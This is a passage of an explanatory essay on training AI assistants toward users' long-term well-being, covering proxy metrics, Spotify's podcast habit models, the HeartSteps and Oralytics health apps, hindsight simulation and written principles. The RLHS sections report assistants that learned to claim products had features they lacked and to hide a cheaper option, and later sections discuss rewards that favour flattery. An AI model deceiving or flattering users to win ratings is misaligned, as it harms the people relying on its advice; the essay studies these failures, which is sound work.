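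Adding measurements helps, because a trick that raises one of them may not raise the others. Measuring time spent on the seller's website, for instance, would help to expose the clickbait. Another approach is to choose a proxy by how the long-term outcome changes when the system raises the proxy, instead of by how well the proxy predicts that outcome. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this for an Alibaba shopping search engine, and the value of sales over 41 days was 0.36% higher than with the usual proxy. The comparison was randomised, so the gain is good evidence that the method worked there. But the system learns the effect of raising the proxy from records of past shoppers, in which hidden factors can influence both the proxy and sales. It also had real sales to learn from within a set number of days, whereas a developer who wants to improve people's character has no comparable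 figure.

### Early signs of flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI developers to have early measurements of this kind. They object that current tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly score a model's answers to single questions, which shows nothing about the user. They call for long studies of whether an assistant acts as a scaffold for growth or a crutch. Because such studies are hard to run on a large scale, they also propose several signs that might predict later flourishing:

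- an immediate change in the user's sense of autonomy (acting by her own choice), competence (being able to do things) or relatedness (being connected to others)
- a shift from impulsive desires towards desires she endorses on reflection
- "scaffolded success", where the assistant helps her finish a task and also builds the skill to do the next one alone, or to supervise it expertly

The first group comes from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation according to which people need all three to do well. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on that theory rather than on a test of whether a change caused by an AI system predicts later outcomes. Even if people who feel competent tend to flourish, that would satisfy only the easier half of Prentice's criterion, because it would not show that an assistant has helped someone by making her feel competent tonight.

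Experiments described earlier give some reason for doubt. The Turkish students who used the tutoring version of GPT-4 thought they had done better on the exam, but they hadn't. People who talked to a sycophantic assistant felt more understood but ended up slightly less satisfied with their contact with others, so a question about relatedness would have to refer specifically to other people. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for a fortnight did not feel more competent and in control until two weeks afterwards, so an immediate measurement would have missed the change.

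Scaffolded success is more promising, because a developer can test it by taking the assistant away, as the Turkish exam did. The timing matters, though, because cramming can beat spaced practice on a test taken right after studying. A test a few days later would take longer but would probably be a better predictor.

### A trial of the early signs

The month-long chatbot trials measured how people felt early on and how they were doing later, but they were not designed to test whether the early measurements could stand in for the later ones. A trial to test this would need to run for at least six months and compare assistants that help in different ways. One could do the task, another could give hints, a third could coach, and a fourth could coach with a lot of flattery. Developers would train a fifth specifically to raise the early measurements, and a sixth group would have no assistant.

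Researchers would ask people about autonomy, competence and relatedness after the first sessions and give them an unaided test a few days later. At six months and a year, they would test people's skills again and ask about their well-being and how often they saw their friends. If people with the same early scores did equally well later whichever assistant they had used, the early measurements would come close to meeting Prentice's criterion.

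The researchers could also hide one group's late results and predict them from the other groups. Bernard, Lee and Wang apply a similar check to nine long-running trials in development economics in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, comparing the index's estimate with the effect each trial measured. The fifth assistant would be the hardest test. If its users had excellent early scores and ordinary results a year later, developers could still use the early signs to monitor an assistant, but they shouldn't train on them.

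The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. If a quarter of participants dropped out, it would have to start with roughly 12,600 people. The French trial of personal conversations with AI recruited over 12,000, so recruiting that many is realistic, although keeping people for a year is much harder than keeping them for 28 days.

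One trial would still not be enough to build a reliable index. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a company that wants to learn the weights from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measurements. They also find that surrogates work well only for changes similar to those in the experiments. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a shared library of indices that have matched long-term results. For AI assistants, each entry would take about a year to produce, and by then most users would have moved on to newer models. An entry on assistants that hand over finished essays might still be useful, since newer models can do that too, but one that depended on a particular model's manner would probably be out of date.

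## Can systems be trained on outcomes that take weeks or months to appear?

Some developers have trained live systems on slow outcomes instead of substitutes that can be measured sooner. The best-documented examples come from Spotify, where the outcome is how often people return to a podcast over two months. Health researchers have built systems with more worthwhile targets, such as walking and brushing teeth, but these systems learn mainly from what people do within minutes or hours.

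### Delay, credit and noise

A developer who wanted to train an assistant on how well the German learner writes six months later would face noise as well as delay and credit assignment. Suppose that coaching her through all twenty-six weekly essays, instead of writing them for her, raises her later test score by 0.2 standard deviations. A trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But training adjusts individual choices, so the developer would need to measure whether coaching helped on a particular evening. If every essay contributes equally, one evening's coaching raises the score by 0.2/26, or about 0.008 standard deviations. Detecting an effect 26 times smaller takes 26² = 676 times as many people, or about 265,000 in each group.

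This is why Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal. At Spotify, the effects of even large and lasting changes to recommendations are often hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between users. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a recommender system can keep influencing a user's satisfaction over 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

The value of one choice can also depend on later ones. Recommending a new podcast may help only if the app shows it again next week. Similarly, an evening a language learner spends on word order is worth more if the assistant returns to the subject. But in a large company, different teams control the home page, the search results and the playlists, and each usually optimises its own immediate results.

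### Spotify's model of habit

Maystre and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that a recommendation does its long-term good by starting a habit with one show. Their system therefore doesn't try to predict everything a person will do in the next two months. It predicts how many days she will come back to the recommended show. In simplified form, a recommendation is worth

(chance she listens if the app recommends the show − chance she listens anyway) × (1 + extra days she returns because she listened)

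where the 1 stands for today's listen. The subtraction deals with credit, since a recommendation earns nothing for listening that would have happened without it.

People rarely find a particular new show by themselves. Spotify chose recommendations for one group of users but never displayed them, and those users were roughly a tenth as likely to discover the show. For unfamiliar shows, the researchers could therefore ignore the small terms and use

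score = chance of listening × (1 + expected return days)

Say the learner has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity chat show and would return to it on 2 days. She has a 5% chance of trying a German-language serial but would return to it on 14 days. The chat show scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 and the serial scores 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. Spotify's previous method, which ranked shows by the chance of a first listen, would have recommended the chat show.

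Spotify already had a model that estimated the chance that a person would listen to a show. To predict on how many days the person would return, the researchers took everyone who had discovered a show anywhere in the app more than 60 days earlier and counted the days each person came back to it in the 59 days after discovery. They fitted a model that predicts this number from a person's tastes. Including discoveries from across the app gave them far more data, but it assumes that people who find a show through a recommendation return as often as similar people who searched for it. The forecasts matched the later results almost perfectly, which supports the assumption.

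In the first live test, each user saw one recommendation in a banner on the home screen. The old and new methods chose the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, people who got the new method's choice spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days and listened to it on 32% more days, although fewer of them tried it. The median also rose by more than 80%, so the gain didn't come from just a few heavy listeners.

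The 81% refers only to time spent with one recommended show. A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks and measured all podcast listening. By the eighth week, total podcast minutes were 1.7% higher, and 5.4% more people had found at least one show they stuck with. The gain built up over many weeks, so a short test would have underestimated it. The researchers didn't report whether the extra podcasts replaced music, reading or sleep.

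They also claim that their approach can reduce the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. To show this, they compared ways of telling whether the old or new banner method was better. Total podcast listening over 60 days could not show which was better, even with data from 2.56 million people. Its standard error was more than 350 times as large as the habit model's. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, matching the habit model would take about 350², or roughly 120,000, times as much data. But total listening was the noisiest alternative, and adding up each person's minutes with the recommended show also did far better than that.

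Much of the gain depends on assuming that a recommendation affects only the show it recommends. Maystre and colleagues accept that this is a simplification, because a successful recommendation may displace other listening and a poor one may annoy someone into closing the app. The developer of an assistant that teaches German could use a similar shortcut by checking, a month after a lesson on verbs, whether the learner puts her verbs in the right place, instead of testing all her German. The result would be much less noisy, but it wouldn't show whether the lesson had put her off the language.

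### Forecasts that improve every day

The habit model still has to wait 60 days before it can learn from a new show. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang and colleagues shorten the wait by forecasting the 60-day result and revising the forecast as each day's figures arrive. (A "bandit" is a problem in which a system repeatedly chooses between options while it learns which is best.) The researchers first learn from older shows how often listeners typically return on each day, how much shows differ, and how returns on one day relate to returns on another. The forecast for a new show starts from the typical pattern, and the show's early figures then change the forecast for the remaining days.

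This method of updating is called a Bayesian filter. With only one early measurement, the update is

new forecast = old forecast + C/(S + N) × (observed value − expected value)

C measures how closely the early figure and the final result vary together, S is how much the early figure truly varies between shows, and N is the noise, which falls as more people listen.

Suppose a typical show brings listeners back on 6 of the next 59 days, and 20% of them return on the third day. Among older shows, that 20% varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so S is 25. Each extra point goes with 0.3 more return days, so C is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. Now 30% of a new show's first 100 listeners return on the third day. With 100 listeners N is about 16, and the forecast becomes

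6 + 7.5/(25 + 16) × 10 ≈ 7.8 days

With 10,000 listeners, N would be only about 0.16, and the same figure would raise the forecast to about 9 days, because the filter adjusts its forecast more when it has more data.

Zhang and colleagues combine the filter with Thompson sampling. For each user, the system draws a random value from each show's current range of plausible results, then recommends the show with the highest draw. If an established show is known to bring people back on 7 days, and the forecast for a new one is 6 with a standard deviation of 2, the new show has the higher draw about 31% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.3 and the forecast stays at 6, it almost never does. The system therefore tries uncertain shows often enough to learn about them and drops the poor ones quickly.

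In simulations with listening records from 200 real shows, this combination did only slightly worse than an imaginary system that had all 60 days of data immediately. A system that optimised for listeners returning the next day kept choosing the wrong shows. But when the researchers removed what the filter had learned from older shows, the combination did about as badly as a system that waited the full 60 days. The method is fast only when developers have complete records of similar cases, which the inventor of a new way to teach German would not have.

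Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users, comparing the filter with Maystre and colleagues' method. Each time the app displayed a recently released show, users of the filter version were nearly 30% more likely to discover it. Per display, they also spent over 50% more days and minutes with the show over the following 60 days. Across all shows, active days per display rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly. The filter version always ranked shows by its best forecast and did not use Thompson sampling, because deliberate experimentation wasn't a priority for the teams running the test. The test is therefore evidence for the filter but not for Thompson sampling, which is supported only by the simulations.

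### Is listening a good target?

These tests show that a company can optimise habits that form over two months, but not whether those habits are worth having. Spotify's reward counts each day as 1 if the person listens to the show and 0 if she doesn't. A twenty-lesson German course therefore scores 20 if a learner takes one lesson a day and stops when she has finished, while a chat show she plays every night for two months as she falls asleep scores 60.

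Retention, the measure of whether people keep coming back, thus counts against products that solve a user's problem for good. This matters even more for an assistant than for a podcast. A developer who trained on return visits would record a failure when a learner learned to write to her landlord without help and asked the assistant for less, or when a physiotherapy patient's knee recovered and the patient deleted the app.

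Retention is some evidence of value. People learn little from a course they abandon after one lesson, and returning on twenty different days is better evidence of interest than a single click. But use also strengthens habits, as Allcott and colleagues found with social media, so a system rewarded for habitual use can increase its reward by creating habits people would rather not have.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube ranks videos for "long-term user satisfaction". The reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch, which is arguably a better target than the number of days they listen. In live tests lasting weeks, the system's first version raised YouTube's main measure of satisfaction by 0.21%, and a later improvement added 0.66%. However, the system trains on users' behaviour over the past few days, so despite the "long-term" label,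 it evidently doesn't learn from anything that happens months later.

Mathematically, the filter could be applied to outcomes other than listening. A developer could replace the 60 daily figures with a short unaided German test each month and forecast the score at six months. Collecting the data would be difficult. Spotify records every listen automatically, and Zhang and colleagues had 8.77 million individual listening histories. A language test takes effort from the learner, and people who have given up on the assistant are probably the least likely to take it. If the developer analysed only those who did, an assistant could appear to teach very well because its weaker students had left.

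### Prompts to walk

HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to be more active. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the algorithm behind its second version, designed for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was mildly raised. Participants wore a Fitbit. Five times a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a suggestion for some activity that suited the person's current situation. Its reward was

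r = log(steps in the next 30 minutes)

The logarithm makes a rise from 100 steps to 200 count as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

An algorithm that optimised for only the next half-hour would send too many suggestions, because they tend to help immediately but people get tired of them. In the first HeartSteps study, which followed 37 adults for 42 days, the app sent suggestions at random, with a 30% chance each time. Their effect on walking declined over the study. Liao and colleagues also reviewed five earlier health apps that learned during use. Only one was designed to optimise for anything beyond the immediate result, and its horizon was one week.

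HeartSteps keeps track of how much prompting each person has had with a number the researchers call the dosage:

X′ = 0.95X + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision

X′ = 0.95X if it hasn't

A single suggestion loses half its weight after about 14 decisions, or just under three days. Someone who received one at every opportunity would approach a dosage of 20. Each night, the algorithm estimates how much another suggestion would reduce future rewards at each dosage. This delayed cost is written η(X), and the algorithm sends a suggestion only if

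immediate benefit > η(X)

The algorithm again uses Thompson sampling. It draws the benefit of a suggestion at random from its current range of estimates, and sends the suggestion if that benefit exceeds the delayed loss in reward. Suppose it estimates that a suggestion will raise the reward by 0.10, or about 10% more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the delayed loss is 0.05, it sends the suggestion 84% of the time. If recent prompting has raised the loss to 0.15, it does so only 16% of the time. The real algorithm also keeps these probabilities away from 0 and 100%, so that researchers can later compare what happened with and without a suggestion.

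Learning the full 90-day consequences of every prompt would be possible in principle but difficult, because the algorithm makes at most 450 decisions per person and step counts are noisy. A wrist tracker can mistake hand movements for walking, for example. Liao and colleagues point out that a longer horizon makes estimates more variable and slows learning, and a participant may lose interest before the algorithm has learned anything useful. The dosage is a compromise that represents one important delayed effect with a single number.

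Walking is much closer to a real long-term good than listening to podcasts, but the reward covers only half an hour of steps, and a walk after lunch may replace one the person would have taken after dinner. The delayed term is also only a penalty. It discourages nagging but does not reward the app if a month of well-timed suggestions leaves someone with a lasting habit of walking to work. Spotify's model is more ambitious in this respect because it is designed to predict lasting habits.

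In a trial with few participants, an algorithm may also seem to have discovered that one man responds well to morning suggestions when he just happened to have a few active mornings. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses data from a HeartSteps trial with 91 users to develop a resampling method for checking whether apparent personalisation is more than chance.

Measurement can also burden users. An app may have to ask people how stressed or tired they are, and people who keep getting questions may start to ignore everything it sends. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) simulates this problem with a model based on HeartSteps. An algorithm that chose when to measure did significantly better than simpler methods in some versions of the simulation, but in others it was best never to measure. A developer who replaced clicks with weekly questions about well-being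 would have to consider the same risk.

### Prompts to brush

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, works with an electric toothbrush that records how they brush. Before each morning and evening brushing, an algorithm decides whether to send a message. The message might offer the chance to win a gift, comment on recent brushing or explain something about oral health. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes a plan to enrol about 70 people for ten weeks. This would produce 140 decisions per person, or about 9,800 in total, which is very little data for learning delayed effects.

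The designers therefore wrote the delayed effect into the reward themselves. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, meaning that it learns which action works best in each situation but assumes that an action has no effect on later situations. Without a correction it would treat every message as free. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) corrects this with the formula

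R = Q − C

where Q is the quality of the next brushing and C is the expected damage to the effect of future messages. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the rule for C. It is zero if the app sends nothing. If the app sends a message, C includes one penalty when the person has been brushing well and has already had a fair number of messages, and another when she has had a great many, however well she brushes.

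Suppose a message improves the next brushing by 10 units and each penalty is 8.

| Recent brushing | Recent messages | Cost C | Net gain from a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or poor | Few | 0 | +10 |
| Poor | A great many | 8 | +2 |
| Good | A fair number | 8 | +2 |
| Good | A great many | 16 | −6 |

The algorithm stops prompting good brushers once it has sent them enough messages, but continues to prompt people who brush badly. This seems sensible if the designers choose the right penalties for sending messages. If the penalties are too high, the app will send too few messages to people it could have helped, and if they are too low, people will learn to ignore it. The earlier study the designers used had recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days without sending any messages, so it could not show how quickly people tire of them.

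*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm's use in a registered trial and plans for a second, randomised phase in spring 2025. The paper evaluates the algorithm's design. Randomisation matters for finding out whether the app is worth having, because people who join a study about their teeth may brush better even without messages.

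Oralytics learns from brushing sessions rather than from the state of people's teeth years later. Dentists already have good reasons, independent of the app, to believe that regular brushing protects teeth, so a developer doesn't have to establish this from 70 people's data. A short-term target is a reasonable choice when other research has already linked it to the long-term good. For language learning, such a target might be a vocabulary test after several days, but there is no equivalent for friendship or character.

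### Learning between trials

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* why reinforcement learning's successes in games don't transfer easily to people. An agent that learned to beat champion players of a racing game practised entirely in a realistic simulator, where crashes did no harm, and the game didn't change much afterwards. A health app has no such simulator, so each experiment risks burdening or harming someone, and a person who has had enough can delete the app. Technology and habits also change within a few years, so what an algorithm learned in one trial may be partly out of date by the next.

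Gazi and colleagues cite several trials from 2024 and 2025 in which reinforcement learning showed promise for personalising health support. They recommend running such systems in a series of deployments. During each one, the algorithm learns from whatever it can observe quickly. Researchers then analyse the data, revise the algorithm and deploy it again.

Researchers could also use slow outcomes in a series of this kind, even when those outcomes arrive too late and are too few to train the algorithm directly. At the end of a HeartSteps trial, for example, they could check whether the people whose step counts rose also had lower blood pressure. For an assistant that teaches German, they could compare the points it earned for each learner with how well that learner wrote six months later. If the short-term measure didn't match the later outcome, they could change the reward before the next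 deployment. Each correction would take the length of a trial plus the wait for the outcome, so a team might manage one or two a year, while the HeartSteps algorithm updates every night.

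## Can a person's later judgement supply the training signal?

The people an assistant has helped could also judge the help themselves once they know how things turned out. In six months the German learner will know whether she can write a letter unaided, so her opinion of tonight's lesson should be better informed then than it is tonight. A developer who doesn't want to wait could simulate the outcome, show it to a rater and collect the rating immediately. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

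### Forecasts and outcomes

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess what will happen if she follows it, and the assistant's own words shape her guess. If it tells her that a television has 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), she expects to be pleased with it and gives a high rating, whether or not the claim is true. Liang and colleagues call the value she expects the foresight value, and contrast it with a hindsight value that comes from a simulator. In slightly simplified form,

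foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

Here s is the state of the world, such as what the television can do, and z is her state of mind after the conversation. U is how well things then go for her, b is what she believes about the world, and P is what the simulator predicts. Her state of mind affects U in both formulas, because it affects what she buys. In the first formula, it also affects which world she imagines. The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the assistant cannot change its predictions about the television by lying.

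Suppose the television lacks 8K. A set with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, a set without it −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant is honest, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it lies, she is 90% sure that the set has 8K and buys it, expecting

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

so ordinary feedback rewards the lie. Now suppose the outcome comes from a simulator that is wrong about this television 20% of the time. The lie then scores

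0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

and honesty wins, even though the simulator makes mistakes. A more persuasive lie would not change the 20%.

If the simulator were wrong about this set more than half the time, buying would still look better than not buying, and training would favour any reply that led to a sale, including a lie. The method stops an assistant from gaining reward by misleading the rater, but it can't correct the simulator's wrong predictions. If the simulator predicted that people would learn German by reading finished essays, for example, training would reward the assistant for writing them.

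### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of advice: what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. In each scenario a customer had one firm requirement, usually wanted the cheapest option that met it, and could choose one of three options or none. Only the assistant could see the price and eight features of each option, some of them marked as unspecified, so the customer had to ask about them.

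True utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if her choice didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement, divided by the price she paid. A customer who needed an 8K television and paid $1,860 when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations, so no people took part in the training. With ordinary feedback it chose straight after the conversations, while with "partial hindsight" it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement.

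As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility ended at −0.71, which is worse for customers than buying nothing. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With partial hindsight, utility rose to 0.18 and satisfaction was lower, at 0.41. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, weaker model, utility still reached 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulator needn't be very accurate. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast in the restaurant and course tasks.

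The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on ordinary feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
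| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is good evidence that hindsight exposes false claims about products. But the researchers told participants what to want, and the whole study took about five minutes. The course adviser sounds closer to the German learner's case, but its utility score depended on what a course offered and what it cost, and nobody took the course.

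The method also allowed assistants to mislead people. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but an assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that the $950 one was the only option. She bought it, and it met her requirement. Because partial hindsight didn't reveal the cheaper option to her, she had no reason to regret the purchase.

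### A few turns ahead

A related approach stays inside the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for up to three further turns, and the reply earns the average over several continuations of

task success − penalty for length + interactivity

where another language model judges the interactivity. If a programmer asks for a function that splits a text file into words, an ordinary assistant guesses what he wants and often guesses wrong. A question about his preferences looks useless at first, because it contains no code, but it scores well two turns later when the code works.

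Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with either the trained assistant or an untrained version of the same model. With the trained assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people took 10.4% less time. Looking ahead helps an assistant find out what someone wants. But the best strategy for the essay might be to ask the learner three good questions and then write it for her. The reward measures the quality of the finished document, and the length penalty covers text the user writes as well as text she reads, so it would penalise her own practice.

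Later work in this line still relies on users' immediate responses, real or simulated. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant predicts how the user would reply to a draft and revises the draft before sending it. It learns to predict partly from a simulated user, which reports afterwards how it would have answered drafts it never saw. *WildReward* (2026) takes its signal from the next messages real people send, seconds after the reply, and treats an enthusiastic follow-up question as a sign of a good answer.

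### Asking people weeks later

Anderson and colleagues propose asking real users who opt in to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate assistants and, if the answers proved valid, to train them. In training, developers could compare whole series of conversations and favour those that ended in less regret over those that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner." This is the most resource-intensive of the three options Anderson and colleagues describe. A less demanding one is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the first part of a conversation. The least demanding is to reward single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's point of view, once researchers have checked that these features lead to better outcomes.

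Training on such reports still seems to be only a proposal. Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-ups would be sparse, possibly biased and a threat to privacy, since a company would be asking people how their quarrels and breakups had turned out. They answer that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and is audited by nobody. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks current practice is neutral, but the follow-ups would still be noisy.

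Developers have trained language models on delayed results in settings they can rerun. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains agents that manage simulated businesses. It returns a business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, then runs four continuations with the same history and the same future luck. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the agent's decisions. A developer can't return the learner to an earlier day and give her a different lesson, so making this kind of comparison would require simulating her.

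### Simulating a year of study

A customer finds out whether her television has 8K as soon as she switches it on. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a comparison between two assistants can miss if the rater sees only the outcomes up to step N:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 a day, a rater who sees one week of outcomes can miss up to 92% of the largest possible difference. With six months of outcomes the figure is 16%, and with a year it is under 3%. The simulator for a language course would therefore have to look about a year ahead. The formula covers only outcomes that come too late for the rater to see, not those the simulator gets wrong.

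A longer simulation also weakens the protection against deception. In the shopping task, the conversation affected the outcome only through what the customer bought, since nothing the assistant said could change the television. Lessons change the learner, so a simulator needs their content as input to predict how well she will write. The assistant could then learn to give lessons that raise the simulator's predictions, perhaps by confidently using a lot of grammatical terminology, whether or not they improve the learner's German.

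It is also unclear whether language models can simulate people convincingly for long. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against real people in ten shopping scenarios, and it preferred the same store as the majority in all ten. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on other tasks and found the simulated users too cooperative and too generous with their feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated how often assistants would succeed with real people on moderately difficult tasks, but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

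The most relevant failure is that a simulator can understate how much people resist when they lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A simulator read the start of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message. For people who eventually paid, its messages showed about the right level of interest. People who never paid resisted the agent in 25.1% of the messages tested, but their simulated versions resisted in only 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient barely narrowed the gap in its accuracy between buyers and non-buyers.

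An assistant trained with simulated learners of this kind would have few examples of people giving up. For the physiotherapy patient with a one-in-five chance of finishing, the plan of twenty sessions was worth −4. If the simulator put his chance at one in two, the plan would appear to be worth 5, and the assistant would learn to recommend it. Chen's preprint covers only one service and single messages, so we can't tell from it how large the error would be over months, but dropping out matters more over months than in one sales conversation.

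Studies of longer periods are only beginning. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) tested 36 language models and found that they got the direction of psychological changes right, but not the size of those changes or how much one person varies over time. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulations of people over long periods as tasks that "remain unsolved". In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on records from long-running surveys to forecast the course of people's lives. This approach may improve on conventional forecasts, which have limited accuracy.

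Even a good forecaster might be wrong about how advice affects people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that hidden common causes can distort experiments on simulated users, just as they distort ordinary records. If a developer tells a simulator that a learner spent a year with a demanding coach, it may simulate a keener learner, because keen people are more likely to choose demanding coaches. The learner would then do well in the simulation even if the coaching were useless.

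### Memory and regret

If the developer waits and asks the real learner, her answer depends on what she remembers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced well-being (how people feel from moment to moment) from remembered well-being (how they judge a period when they look back on it). Remembered judgements tend to depend heavily on the most intense moment and the end, and very little on how long the period lasted.

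Suppose one assistant gives the learner 26 weeks that she would rate 5 out of 10 at the time. Another gives her 24 weeks at 3 and then two at 9. The first course has the higher average, 5 against about 3.5. If she remembered each course as the average of its best week and its last week, she would remember the first as a 5 and the second as a 9. An assistant trained on what she says in June could therefore neglect her until May. Velleman might defend part of her preference, because the second course improves, but he wouldn't say that two good weeks make up for 24 weeks of bad teaching.

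Regret has a different weakness, because it depends on what people know about the alternatives. The customer with the $950 dishwasher had no regrets because nobody had told her about the cheaper one. Likewise, a student whose assistant wrote her essays may be content if she has never seen how well her classmates write after six months of coaching. Training to reduce regret could favour assistants that keep people from making such comparisons. Bad luck also causes regret, as when someone prepares sensibly for an exam and falls ill on the day. Bad luck mostly averages out over many people, but ignorance doesn't if the assistant keeps everyone equally ignorant.

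### A judge who has changed

Liang and colleagues' formulas assume that the user's preferences stay the same throughout. That is reasonable for a customer who wants an 8K television and still wants one when it arrives. Over a year, however, an assistant may change what a user cares about as well as what she believes, and her later judgement will not correct for that. If the assistant persuades her that picture quality is unimportant, she will be satisfied with the wrong television even after she learns the truth about it.

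Imagine that the learner could live through the year twice. In one version, the assistant coaches her, she comes to love German, and in June she rates the year 9 out of 10. In the other, the assistant writes everything for her, and she gradually stops caring about German. She takes up pottery in her free evenings and also rates the year 9. Both versions of her approve of what they have become, much as Paul's vampires do, so their ratings give the developer no reason to prefer either assistant. The second version may be right, since people do drop hobbies for good reasons, and a developer who dismissed her answer would be replacing her opinion of German with his own.

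Questions about facts avoid some of these problems. The developer could ask whether she has written to her landlord without help or spoken to her sister since the quarrel, and her answers would depend less on her mood or on how the year ended. But somebody still has to choose the questions. In September she would have wanted the developer to ask about her German, and by June the second woman would rather talk about her pots.

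## Can written principles or a person's own commitments set the objective?

An assistant may already have changed a user by the time she judges whether it was good for her. Writing down a standard in advance can avoid this problem. Companies now publish long documents on how their assistants should treat users' long-term interests, and train the assistants on them. A user can also set her own standard, for example by asking an assistant on Monday not to write her essay on Thursday.

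### From a sentence to a score

A principle such as "if someone wants to learn, help her do the work herself" has no effect on a model until developers turn it into training data or scores. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, does this by having models criticise their own replies against explicit principles, as Laukkonen and colleagues explain. Developers can use the text in two ways:

1. A model writes a reply, criticises it against the principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model to imitate the rewritten version.
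2. A model writes two replies, and a grader, usually another language model, picks the one that fits the principle better. These choices replace or supplement the contractors' rankings, and training continues as in RLHF.

Anthropic's current "constitution" describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its assistant Claude. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the text directly in training to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

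A principle can reverse the effect of raters' tastes. In the earlier example, raters preferred flattery of the learner's draft 60% of the time, and training with a penalty weight λ of 0.5 raised the share of flattering replies from 30% to 49%. If a grader applying a principle about honest feedback picks the honest reply 80% of the time, the odds in favour of flattery fall from 1.5 to 0.25, and the same training cuts the share of flattering replies from 30% to under 3%.

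Developers often combine several signals, though. If they average the two scores, with weight w on the grader and 1 − w on the raters, flattery becomes rarer only if

1.39w > 0.41(1 − w)

where 1.39 is the honest reply's lead with the grader and 0.41 is the flattering reply's lead with the raters. The grader therefore needs at least 23% of the weight. Below that, the company has a written principle against flattery and a model that flatters more with training. OpenAI thought that something similar had happened in the GPT-4o update.

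A grader that applies a written principle still judges only the reply, so the horizon is as short as before. But the principle records someone's judgement about which replies tend to help people later. It is a rough guess at V, the long-run value that a one-step reward needs to include. Making this guess takes far less work than running a six-month trial, and the guess may well be right, but training will fit a model to a bad principle just as closely as to a good one. For example, a rule that everyone must write a draft first would be a nuisance to someone who needs a letter to her landlord by five o'clock.

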